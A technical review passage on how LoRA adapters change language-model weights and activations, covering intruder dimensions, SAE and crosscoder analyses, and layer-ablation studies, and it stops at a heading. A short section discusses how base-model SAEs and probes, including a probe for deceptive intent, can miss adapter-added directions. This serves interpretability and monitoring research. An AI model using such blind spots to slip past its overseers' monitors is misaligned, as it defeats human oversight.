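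LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa-base, a small text encoder, and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. LLaMA2-7B trained on maths had none at rank 2048, so a high enough rank can make LoRA behave more like full fine-tuning in this respect. However, LoRA produced intruders even at high ranks when the scaling factor α was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank.

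An intruder is a mixture of the old directions, because the singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole space. An equal mixture of five old directions has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each, so it would count as an intruder at the commonly used threshold of 0.5. The term therefore describes a strong direction that doesn't match any single old one, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model has a new feature.

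Shuttleworth and colleagues tested what intruders do by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B adapter trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting (measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text) and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. As a control, they weakened neighbouring singular vectors from pretraining in RoBERTa, and forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting.

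They are sometimes needed for the task, though. The same reduction in a rank-16 maths adapter reduced forgetting by 46.5% but lowered accuracy by 15%.

These results also suggest that LoRA does not always protect the base model. When training on one task, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even at similar accuracy, but at high learning rates it caused more. It also caused more when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. In the ResNet experiment by Marchetta and colleagues, LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, so the outcome evidently depends on the model and training procedure.

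Shuttleworth and colleagues add up the intruders across all matrices, so their total doesn't show which layers contain them. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, counts them by layer in RoBERTa-large. The query and value matrices, both used to compute attention, had similar numbers, though the query matrix had more in some layers and the value matrix had more in others. A layer with few intruders could still have strong ones, so the count alone is a poor measure of how much a layer changed.

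### When an update becomes an intruder

Whether an update becomes an intruder depends on the matrix it joins as well as its own size. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict the critical strength from the singular values of the frozen matrix. If θ̄ is the threshold for that matrix and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the trained product BA, an intruder should appear once someone multiplies the adapter by

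s* = θ̄ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA)).

The adapter's normal strength is s = 1. If the threshold is 6 and the largest singular value of the scaled update is 4, then s* = 6/4 = 1.5, so the adapter has no intruder at normal strength but would have one at double strength.

Across 18 adapters for seven models, the formula came within a factor of two of the observed threshold for 82% of matrices, but assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold did equally well. The formula was more useful for separating matrices that contained intruders at normal strength from those that didn't, with an average score of 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

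The theory also explains why LoRA differs from full fine-tuning. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads its update over many and leaves each one below the threshold. This fits Luo and colleagues' vision result, where LoRA changed the weights much more than full fine-tuning did but changed late activations less.

At rank 256, the share of adapted matrices with intruders was 0% in OLMo-2, 8 to 17% in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 45% in Mamba and 91% in Mistral. Xie and Alanwar call each matrix a layer, so these figures don't directly compare early and late blocks. But most of Mistral's early blocks must have intruders. Its 32 blocks all have the same kinds of matrix, so the 9% of matrices without intruders would fill only about three blocks, even if they were all in the earliest ones.

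The models also differed in how much a stronger adapter damaged them. Doubling the strength of the rank-256 Mistral adapter raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 9,092. Quadrupling the strength of a rank-16 adapter on OLMo-2 raised perplexity only from 6.0 to 7.5. A finding about what LoRA preserves in one model may therefore not hold for another.

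### The same output directions at different depths

By the earlier gradient argument, adapters might all push the residual stream in a common direction. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in trained adapters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and examined the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream.

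The strongest output direction was highly similar across layers, and so was the space spanned by the four strongest directions. Two random sets of m directions in d dimensions overlap by about m/d, which is 0.001 for 4 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Within a layer, the attention and MLP updates also overlapped much more than expected by chance.

If early adapters wrote only general features and late ones wrote task-specific features, their output directions should have differed more than this. But layers that share an output direction don't necessarily reinforce each other. For an input x, an update σuvᵀ adds the vector σ(vᵀx)u, whose sign and size depend on x, so two layers could use the same output direction and partly cancel. Tian and colleagues compare directions without regard to sign, so their measure can't distinguish reinforcement from cancellation.

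Changing the strengths of the components without changing their directions improved accuracy on a commonsense test by up to 4.4 points, and even random changes sometimes beat the original adapter. The strength of a direction in the update is therefore an unreliable guide to its usefulness.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Weight analysis can identify the directions a matrix uses, but not which of them represent features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find features in activations, on the assumption that a model has more features than dimensions but uses only a few features for each token.

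An SAE rewrites an activation h in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec gives that feature's direction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of z, which keeps most entries of z at zero. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of features, and researchers find out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

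Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-9B. The ones discussed here have 16,384 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A dictionary this large will normally span the whole space, so no drift can lie entirely outside it. Intruder dimensions raise the same difficulty. A useful definition must therefore count a feature as new when the dictionary can't describe it with a few active entries.

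### The Gemma-2-9B study

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 Alpaca examples, applying LoRA only to the attention matrices. He recorded the drift at six of the model's 42 layers and trained a separate SAE on it for each rank and layer. The table shows the range across the four ranks at five of those layers.

| Layer | Norm of the drift | CKA, base and adapted activations | CKA, base activations and drift | Error of the drift's own SAE |
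| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 18–22 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.30–0.36 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 18 | 61–74 | 0.960–0.987 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.39–0.41 |
| 22 | 81–93 | 0.955–0.983 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.39–0.44 |
| 32 | 186–195 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.55–0.58 | 0.55–0.60 |
| 38 | 321–345 | 0.935–0.950 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.61–0.65 |

(The error is the length of what the SAE fails to reconstruct, divided by the length of the drift, on examples that neither the adapter nor the SAE had seen.)

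In the second and third columns, drift at rank 4 grew about 18-fold from layer 5 to layer 38, while the similarity between base and adapted activations was extremely high at layer 5 and above 0.93 everywhere. This looks like the usual preservation result, but Prasanth K does not divide the drift by the size of the base activations. Residual streams usually grow with depth, so the relative increase in drift is probably much smaller than 18-fold.

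The study also describes the drift as the exact contribution of the adapter, BAx. This is true for the output of a single adapted matrix when its input hasn't changed. By layer 5, the drift also includes the effects of adapters in earlier layers and the resulting changes in the frozen weights' outputs. Even in the first block, the adapters on the query and key matrices affect the residual stream only through the attention pattern, which depends nonlinearly on their outputs.

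More seriously, the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, which Prasanth K calls the work's main limitation. The training loss fell from about 2.0 to 1.0, so the adapters learned something about the training data. But if a model's behaviour hasn't visibly changed, it is hard to identify the features behind a new behaviour, and high CKA is less surprising.

### Chance baselines for the new directions

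Prasanth K's main claim is that adapters use feature directions geometrically separate from the base model's. He matched each direction in the drift's dictionary to the most similar direction in the Gemma Scope dictionary. The median cosine similarity of these matches was between 0.066 and 0.067 in the conditions he lists. He compares this with a chance value of about zero and calls the alignment weak but non-zero.

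Zero is the average cosine for one random pair, but the study reports the best of 16,384 comparisons. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or 0.0167. For the best of 16,384 to exceed some value half the time, each comparison must exceed it with a probability of about 0.00004, which corresponds to 3.93 standard deviations. The expected median is therefore

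3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066.

The typical direction in the drift's dictionary matches the base dictionary no better than a random direction would. New features unrelated to the old ones could produce this result, and so could entries that the SAE never learned to use. An entry that never becomes active gets no training signal, so its direction stays at its random starting value. Prasanth K does not report how many entries were unused. Repeating the comparison without them would be an easy check.

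A small minority of directions, between 0.2 and 0.6% (about 40 to 100 in each dictionary), did match some base feature with a cosine of at least 0.3. Random directions would essentially never reach 0.3, because it is 18 standard deviations from zero. These matches are the clearest sign of reuse in the cosine data, and they occur in both early and late layers.

The second test compares whole subspaces by their principal angles. The first angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, the second is between the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Prasanth K used the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary and found mean angles of 72 to 75 degrees. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space have a mean angle of about 77 degrees, so the dictionaries were, if anything, slightly closer than chance. He also found no angle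 below 20 degrees, but the smallest angle between two such random subspaces is near 59 degrees, so this isn't evidence of unusual separation either.

His robustness check is stronger evidence for this. He repeated the comparison with 64 to 512 directions and found that the mean angle stayed within 2 degrees of the original values. But the angle expected by chance falls from about 83 degrees for 64 directions to 71 for 512. If the mean angle stayed in the low or mid seventies with only 64 directions, the strongest parts of the two dictionaries overlapped clearly more than random subspaces would.

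Chance gives only a lower reference point for how well SAE dictionaries match. An upper one would come from training two SAEs on the same base activations with different random seeds, which would show how well dictionaries match when the underlying features are the same. Prasanth K acknowledges that he lacks this baseline. Without it, a low match could partly reflect ordinary variation between SAEs.

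### How old features can look new

Even a perfectly trained drift SAE could make a change to an old feature look like a new feature. Suppose fine-tuning halves the activity of a base feature with direction d. The drift then points along −d, and the SAE would learn that direction. Its cosine with d is −1, but Prasanth K looks for the largest positive cosine, so the match doesn't count.

Mixtures of base features cause a similar problem. If a task raises twelve orthogonal base features by the same amount, the drift SAE may learn their sum as one direction. Its cosine with each of the twelve is 1/√12, or about 0.29, just below the study's cutoff of 0.3. The direction would be classed as weakly aligned even though the adapter changed only existing features.

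When Prasanth K passed the drift through the Gemma Scope SAEs, the reconstruction error was always larger than the drift itself, at 2.15 to 2.46 times its length at layer 5. This doesn't establish that the base dictionary can't describe the drift, because those SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Each SAE adds a constant, b_dec, to its output. That constant suits a typical activation, so when the input is only a small difference, adding it can make the error larger than the input.

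The layer-5 numbers fit this explanation well. Suppose the SAE's output always had a length of 41 and pointed at right angles to the drift. For the rank-4 drift, which has a length of 18.1, the relative error would be

√(18.1² + 41²) / 18.1 ≈ 2.5.

The reported value is 2.46. The same assumed output predicts the errors at the other three ranks to within 3%. The errors are close to what we would expect if the SAE's output were almost unrelated to the drift, though this doesn't prove that a constant caused the failure.

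The feature overlap has the same weakness. Fewer than 0.4% of the Gemma Scope features active on the drift were also active on the base activation at layer 5, compared with 4 to 6% at layer 38. If 60 of the 16,384 features were active on a base activation, random overlap would be about 0.4%, so the late-layer overlap could be well above chance. A better test would encode the base and adapted activations separately and compare their active features.

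The fourth column of the table gives some evidence for reuse in late layers. The CKA between the base activations and the drift was nearly 0.7 at layer 38, so the drift arranged tokens in much the same way as the base model did. An adapter that only made every base activation 5% larger would score 1, and outlier tokens could also raise the score. Still, the drift resembled the base activations more where it was largest than in the middle of the network.

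### Testing base-model tools on the adapted model

A fair test of whether a base-model SAE transfers is to run it on the adapted model's whole activations and compare its reconstruction error at every layer with its error on the base model for the same texts. Researchers can also replace each model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the prediction loss rises. If it rises more in the adapted model, the SAE is missing something that this model uses.

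A linear probe's score is w·h, so a drift d changes it by w·d. If w has length 1 and is unrelated to the drift, the typical change is the length of the drift divided by √3584. In the rank-4 Gemma model, that is 0.3 at layer 5 and 5.4 at layer 38. If the drift points along w, the changes are 18 and 321.

Whether this drift breaks the probe depends on how far apart the classes are at that layer. Choosing a new threshold fixes the problem if every score shifts by the same amount, but the probe needs retraining if the drift changes the order of the scores.

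Some evidence suggests that simple linear tools still work even after full fine-tuning, since the tuned-lens corrections that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA mostly worked on Vicuna. But these corrections only had to recover the model's next-token prediction, so a probe for a rare feature, such as an intention to deceive, could fail while the lens still worked.

### Activation differences and crosscoders

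Another approach is to study the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations directly, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data, so the difference affected behaviour and was not just a readable by-product. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, so they may be weaker in models with more varied training.

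A strong direction in the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations can be a feature the base model already had. For example, if fine-tuning on cake recipes makes an existing baking feature active on every text, that feature will show up in the difference.

A crosscoder can help separate these cases. It is an SAE that reads both models' activations for the same input and produces one shared list of feature activities, z. It then reconstructs each model with its own dictionary:

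ĥ_base = D_base z + b_base

ĥ_adapted = D_adapted z + b_adapted.

Each feature has one vector in the base model and one in the adapted model. If the two vectors have similar directions and equal lengths, fine-tuning has kept the feature. A difference in length means fine-tuning has strengthened or weakened the feature, and a difference in direction means the models represent the same property differently. If the base model's vector has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the adapted model.

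The penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature has strength s in one model, and the crosscoder chooses a reconstructed strength t by minimising

(s − t)² + λt,

where λ sets the penalty and t can't be negative. The best choice is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the adapted model keeps a strength of 0.8. If the same feature had a strength of 0.15 in the base model, the crosscoder sets it to zero and reports it as new.

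This matters particularly for LoRA because the weight analysis by Hu and colleagues suggests that adapters often strengthen connections that were weak in the base model. A crosscoder with this penalty could classify the resulting features as new. Researchers can check this by measuring whether the base model's activations along a supposedly new feature's direction track the same property.

A researcher could also test the common view by training a crosscoder at each layer of the same pair of models and counting how many features were unchanged, stronger, weaker or apparently new. If the view is right, early layers should have mostly unchanged features and later layers should have more new ones. Comparing the base model with a copy that has small random differences added would show how many features would be wrongly counted as new.

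### Monitoring an adapted model

Prasanth K warns that tools trained on a base model may miss what an adapter adds. His reconstruction test doesn't show this, because a monitor would normally receive the adapted model's whole activations. The concern is still reasonable, since a small but important drift can be hard to distinguish from an SAE's ordinary error.

Suppose a base activation has length 100 and the SAE leaves an error of length 20. Fine-tuning adds a drift of length 5 that the SAE misses completely. If the drift is at right angles to the existing error, the total error rises only to

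√(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6.

A monitor for large rises in reconstruction error would probably not detect the missing direction. The active features could also look the same as before, even if a later layer responded strongly to that direction.

This problem may be worst in early layers, where the drift is usually small. Base-model SAEs and probes should give their most familiar-looking readings there, but they may still miss the part of the drift that later layers use. Anyone with the base model can run it and the adapted model on the same text and inspect the difference in their activations at each layer. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the adapted model alone, but it stops the SAE's error on the base activation from hiding the drift.

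## Removing or patching parts of a fine-tuned model

Researchers can test whether early adapters matter by removing them from a trained model and checking whether the new behaviour remains. This test is more direct than similarity scores, which don't show whether the behaviour depends on a small change in an early layer.

Experiments that switch off LoRA adapters one layer at a time mostly find the largest effects in the middle and late layers, which moderately supports the claim that early adapters are unimportant. However, a study of Qwen2.5-0.5B found that the first three layers were among the most important on every dataset. That study disturbed whole layers, so its result may describe the base model more than the adapters.

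### Ablation, patching and attribution

When researchers ablate (remove) part of a model, their choice of replacement affects what the experiment measures. Setting a block's output to zero removes everything the block does, including what it learned in pretraining. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs removes only the part that varies between inputs. Setting the product BA to zero removes only what fine-tuning added, so the layer uses only W₀.

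Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output recorded from the same component in another run. For example, a researcher could run a sentiment classifier on "The film was superb" and on the same sentence with "superb" blanked out, then copy the output of layer 10 from the blanked run into the original one. If the classifier no longer predicts "positive", layer 10's output carried information needed for that prediction. With a LoRA model, the two runs can instead use the same text, once with the adapters on and once with them off.

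Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one component passes to another. Researchers call this connection an edge. Even a small language model has thousands of edges, so patching each in turn is slow. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use a faster method called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of every edge from one run on the original text, one on a corrupted text, and the gradients. The score for the edge from component u to component v is

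|average of g · (e − e′)|,

where e is what u contributes to v's input on the original text, e′ is its contribution on the corrupted text, and g is the gradient of the task score with respect to v's input.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. Suppose v outputs max(0, a − 1), and corrupting the text lowers its input a from 3 to 0. The gradient at a = 3 is 1, so the estimated effect is 3. The true effect is 2, because v's output can't fall below zero.

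Researchers therefore need to check the highest-scoring edges by patching them. When Li and colleagues patched their top 400 edges, performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges. The method finds important edges, although patching random ones also does a lot of damage.

### Important layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang trained rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model. They used four datasets: English and Chinese versions of the Alpaca instructions, Code-Alpaca (programming tasks) and Dolly (dialogue). They then intervened on the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts in separate runs. A layer's score combines the resulting changes in the probability of the token the adapted model ranked first before the intervention.

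Layers 0, 1 and 2 were the only layers among the seven highest-scoring for all four datasets. The rest of the top seven varied by dataset, and included layers 10, 12 and 14 for Code-Alpaca and layers 17 and 23 for Chinese Alpaca.

The lists overlapped by 39.5% on average, counting the layers two lists share as a fraction of all the layers on either. Random lists of seven would overlap by about 18%. Layers 0 to 2 account for most of the difference. Three of the six pairs of lists overlapped by 27.3%, or 3/11, which means they shared those three layers and nothing else. The highest overlap, 75%, was between the two versions of Alpaca. (The published figures don't quite agree, because the layers named for Code-Alpaca and Dolly include five in common, which would make the average slightly higher than 39.5%.)

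Part of the disagreement between tasks may be sampling noise. When Zuo and colleagues repeatedly scored the base model's layers with new samples of 30 inputs, the lists of the top seven layers overlapped by only 65%.

They suggest that early layers matter because a change there can affect more of the network. But an early layer could have a high score even if its adapter did almost nothing. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.60, and removing layer 0's output reduces this to 0.05 because the later layers no longer receive usable input. The adapted model gives the token 0.70, and the same intervention reduces it to 0.05, for a score of 0.65. Switching off only layer 0's adapter might reduce the probability from 0.70 to 0.69, so the adapter's own effect would be 0.01.

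Zuo and colleagues also scored the layers by zeroing block outputs in the base model, which has no adapters. Across five adapter configurations, the rank correlation between these scores and those from the adapted models was between 0.63 and 0.89, and five of the top seven layers were the same in every configuration. This agreement is useful for choosing layers before training, which is what the researchers wanted, but it is also good evidence that the adapted models' scores largely reflect how much the base model depends on each layer.

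### The adapter-disabled runs

An experiment in the study's appendix better isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues recorded each block's output with all adapters off. They then ran the adapted model on the same text and replaced one block's output with its recording, leaving the other adapted computations in place. This removes fine-tuning's changes to the block's output but keeps what the block did before.

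The study reports the results only as the MLP blocks' share of the total effect, so the experiment can't show whether early layers matter more than late ones. The share was 62 to 64% on three datasets, compared with an average reference share of 58.1% on those datasets without LoRA. The study's main analysis, which intervened on whole blocks in the adapted model, gave 58.4%. That is almost the same as the figure without LoRA, which is further reason to think that the main analysis mostly measured the base model.

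Running the replacement experiment one layer at a time would still not isolate the effect of each layer's adapter. The MLP blocks have no adapters of their own, as in the Whisper study, so replacing the output of an MLP in layer 15 could undo the effect of an adapter in layer 2.

The researchers did switch off individual adapters in another experiment, which compared the query, key and value matrices within each attention layer. The value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect, and the query and key adapters for about 27% each. Those runs could also have shown how each adapter's effect varied with depth, but the researchers reported the results only by matrix type.

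### Training the highest-scoring layers

Zuo and colleagues' Adaptive-LoRA method uses the base-model scores to put adapters only in the highest-scoring layers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with rank-16 adapters, training 8 of the 28 layers gave an average accuracy of 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9% for training all 28. The advantage nearly disappeared in larger models, averaging 0.17 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.23 for Qwen3-32B over three runs.

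They also compared this selection with training the first or last layers of a 36-layer model. The table gives the perplexity on Chinese Alpaca, where lower is better.

| Layers trained | First layers | Last layers | Highest-scoring layers | Random layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 21.05 | 24.62 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 12.32 | 16.42 |
| 20 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.04 | 9.84 |
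| 28 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 6.97 | 7.30 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Adapters in the first layers did better than adapters in the last layers at every size below 36. Leaving adapters out of the first eight layers raised perplexity from 5.75 to 8.04, while leaving them out of the last eight raised it only to 6.55. This experiment is better evidence that early adapters matter than the block scores, because it changed which layers had adapters and left the pretrained layers intact.

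A second experiment found a much smaller loss in performance. Zuo and colleagues trained adapters in 8 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers, choosing either the highest-scoring layers overall or the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the network. Choosing only from the second half raised perplexity by 0.6% on Code-Alpaca and 1.8% on English Alpaca. Training adapters in only the last eight layers raised it by about 2% and 4%, respectively. Layers 0 to 2 were on every top-seven list for this model, but the model learned the tasks nearly as well without adapters there.

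The two experiments used different models and datasets, so it's hard to tell why the early adapters mattered so much more in the first. Together they suggest that adapting early layers can help, but that a high score for a block doesn't mean its adapter is necessary.

### Switching off one layer's adapter at a time

The cleanest way to test a trained adapter is to set BA to zero in one layer and leave everything else unchanged. The researcher measures the model's performance, restores BA, and repeats the test at the next layer. Zeroing BA removes the adapter's contribution at that layer and its effects on later layers, while the pretrained layer still runs.

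In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) applied this design to the attention adapters of RankLLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that ranks search results, made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with rank-32 adapters. They restored the base weights, rather than zeroing or averaging the component's output, to measure what fine-tuning had added.

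They tested the model on 50 search queries, each with one relevant document and 99 random irrelevant ones. Their main measure, NDCG, is 1 if the relevant document comes first and 0.5 if it comes third. The base model averaged 0.199 and the adapted model 0.911. When testing single layers, they also measured the difference between the relevant document's score and the others', because this difference can change even when the ranking doesn't.

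Switching off the attention adapters in layer 14 or 29 reduced this difference the most. When Perlman and colleagues switched off six neighbouring layers at a time, NDCG fell the most for layers 13 to 18. Groups within roughly the first 20 layers generally mattered more than later groups. The early attention adapters were therefore less important than the middle ones, but the results don't show importance rising steadily towards the output.

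They also ran the opposite test, keeping the attention adapters in only one group of six layers. Groups between layers 10 and 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, over half the full gain of 0.712. But the MLP adapters stayed on throughout the network in every test, so part of that gain came from them. Keeping attention adapters in just one layer gave nearly the same gain at most depths, which suggests the MLP adapters contributed a good deal.

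The study is limited in what it can show about early layers. Switching off an early attention adapter leaves that layer's MLP adapter active, so the whole layer doesn't return to its base weights. The early MLP adapters could be important without affecting these results.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. They then zeroed each layer's adapters, both kinds together, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original adapted model's output.

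Removing the adapters in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, and later layers generally had much larger effects than early ones. This is the most direct support for the claim that early adapters are unimportant, since the experiment removed every adapter in a layer and nothing else. However, KL divergence measures any change in the predicted tokens, including changes in wording that leave the answer correct. Ward and colleagues don't report reasoning accuracy after removing a single layer's adapters, so a late adapter could have a large effect on style and a small one on reasoning.

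The adapters generated from video in *Frames2LoRA* also fit this pattern, since their large early updates had little effect on the score. The study projected the shift each layer's adapter caused onto the direction that favours the correct answer, and found the strongest alignment in the later layers. This projection misses any effect that an early adapter has by changing what later layers compute.

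Studies of an older type of adapter, a small trainable network inserted into a frozen model, found similar results. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) reports that removing any one layer's adapters lowered performance by at most 2%. Removing the adapters from layers 0 to 4 barely affected accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *UDApter* (2023), which adapts models to new kinds of text, reports comparable performance after removing the adapters from layers 1 to 6.

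*AdapterDrop* (2020) found an exception. It compared a combination of adapters from eight language tasks with an adapter for a single task. On RTE, another sentence-pair test, the combination kept its advantage until it was removed from the first five layers. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it lost its advantage when removed from the first layer alone. This fits Merchant and colleagues' finding that training BERT to parse grammar changed unusually early layers, so early adapters may matter most for tasks that depend on grammar.

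### Adapters that compensate for one another

Removing one adapter at a time can make a whole group look unimportant. Suppose three early adapters each add 3 points to the score of the correct answer, and the model needs at least 5 points to choose it. Removing any one adapter leaves 6 points, so the answer doesn't change and all three seem unnecessary. Removing two leaves 3 points, and the model gets the answer wrong.

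*The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (2024) studied adapters that taught an English model other languages, removing them from single layers and from groups of layers. Removing a single layer's adapter usually had little effect on perplexity, except in the last two layers, where perplexity rose above 100. For most layers, removing three neighbouring adapters raised perplexity by up to 25 points for Arabic and Hebrew, but by less than 10 for German and French. Early adapters could therefore be necessary only for tasks that require more learning.

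Removing an adapter can also exaggerate its importance, because the remaining adapters were trained to work with it. When Ward and colleagues removed all the MLP adapters from their reasoning model but kept all the attention adapters, it did worse than the base model on one of the three tests. Without the MLP adapters, the attention adapters apparently made the model worse. Likewise, removing early adapters could lower performance because later adapters then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

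Perlman and colleagues tested adapters by removing them and also by keeping them without the others, which helps with both problems. If the model fails without the early adapters but gains nothing from them alone, the early adapters probably work together with the later ones.

### Dropping the adapters above a boundary layer

In *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential*, Chen, Yao and colleagues removed the late adapters as a group. They trained rank-8 adapters in every layer of three language models, then looked for a boundary layer above which the adapters were unnecessary.

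They found this layer in two ways. The manual method uses the logit lens to plot the probability of the correct answer at each layer and places the boundary where the curve starts to rise. The automatic method tries every possible boundary on 500 validation examples and keeps the one with the best score. In both cases, the model then runs without further training, with the adapters switched on up to the boundary and off after it.

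The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. It also includes a model with adapters in only the first 20 layers from the start of training.

| Test | All adapters | Late adapters dropped | Only first 20 layers trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA questions, exact match | 73.1 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| HotpotQA questions, F1 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K maths problems, exact match | 73.1 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
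| Samsum dialogue summaries, ROUGE | 38.2 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| WMT23 English–Chinese translation, BLEU | 33.0 | 35.8 | 33.3 |

Dropping the late adapters hardly lowered any score and clearly improved translation. Across the four datasets, the best boundaries were around layers 15 to 20. The other models gave more mixed results. Llama 2 7B's maths score rose from 36.1 to 38.6, but its HotpotQA F1 score fell from 73.5 to 71.6. Phi-2, a smaller model, got worse at translation.

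The late adapters did affect how the model wrote its answers. Without them, answers were often longer, which lowers F1 because the metric penalises extra words. In a task that called for a single-word answer, 13% of responses were longer after Chen and colleagues dropped these adapters. The researchers think the late adapters mainly shape and format answers, while the earlier ones help the model understand the text and extract information.

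Some of the improvements may be smaller than they appear. The validation and test sets have the same size for HotpotQA (7,405 examples each) and for GSM8K (1,319 each). If they contain the same questions, the researchers chose the boundary partly by using the test data. This wouldn't affect the translation result, where the sets have different sizes.

These results are evidence against the idea that only late adapters matter, but they are weaker evidence that early ones do. The remaining adapters include many in the middle of the network, and Chen and colleagues never removed the lower adapters while keeping the upper ones. They also don't report scores for the models with every adapter off. The models were already capable before fine-tuning, so dropping adapters may have helped on some tests by undoing harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues saw signs of overfitting on the maths and translation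 datasets.

A fairer comparison would divide the network into early, middle and late thirds and remove each in turn. Comparing the resulting scores with the base model's would show how much of the improvement depends on each third.

### Amount of change and causal importance

Li and colleagues tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the ones the task depends on most. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, and six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They fully fine-tuned all four models, so their results concern fine-tuning in general and not LoRA.

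They measured change by comparing each layer's attention patterns and activations before and after training. CKA similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the network, at around 0.7 to 0.9. To measure each layer's importance, they ran edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned model and added up the scores of the top 400 edges in each layer. They corrupted the input texts by hiding the words that conveyed sentiment, the answer to a question, or the whole sentence to translate.

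Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were not reliably the most important. Li and colleagues call the relationship between the amount of change and importance weak, but they give no correlation coefficient.

This result is a useful warning against inferring importance from a CKA curve. But edge attribution patching measures which parts of the fine-tuned model are used for the task, including parts that training didn't change. A base-model attention head that already finds the answer to a question can be highly important without changing at all. The result therefore doesn't show that the largest changes were unimportant. Testing that would require undoing the change at each layer and comparing the effect with the size of the change.

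The important edges may also be less specific to a task than they seem. In Llama-2-7B, the edges for Yelp reviews overlapped by 16.75% with those for SST-2, another sentiment dataset, but by 44.5% with those for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B on one task generally made them worse at a different kind of task. The drop tended to be larger when more components were important to both tasks. The researchers therefore froze these shared components and trained the rest of each model on the first task. In all nine cases, the models did better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%.

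This supports the view that changing shared components causes some of the damage. However, freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, and the study doesn't report a comparison with freezing an equal number of random components. It also doesn't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. Since the frozen components were not grouped by depth, the test has little bearing on whether early layers need to change.

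In RankLLaMA, the layers that changed matched the important layers more closely. Perlman and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased attention from the document to the query in layers 8 to 22, and attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19. Both ranges include layers 10 to 18, where removing the attention adapters did the most harm. They describe this as a correlation and don't claim that these attention patterns improved the rankings. The adapter in layer 29 was also among the most important, although that layer lies outside both ranges.

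## Training adapters in only some layers

Whether a model needs early adapters to learn a new task well depends on the task and the model. Researchers can test this by training adapters at some depths and leaving the other layers frozen from the start. Adapters in the last few layers sometimes work as well as adapters throughout the network, but on questions that take several steps to answer, they can add almost nothing while early adapters provide most of the gain.

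### What a match with full LoRA means

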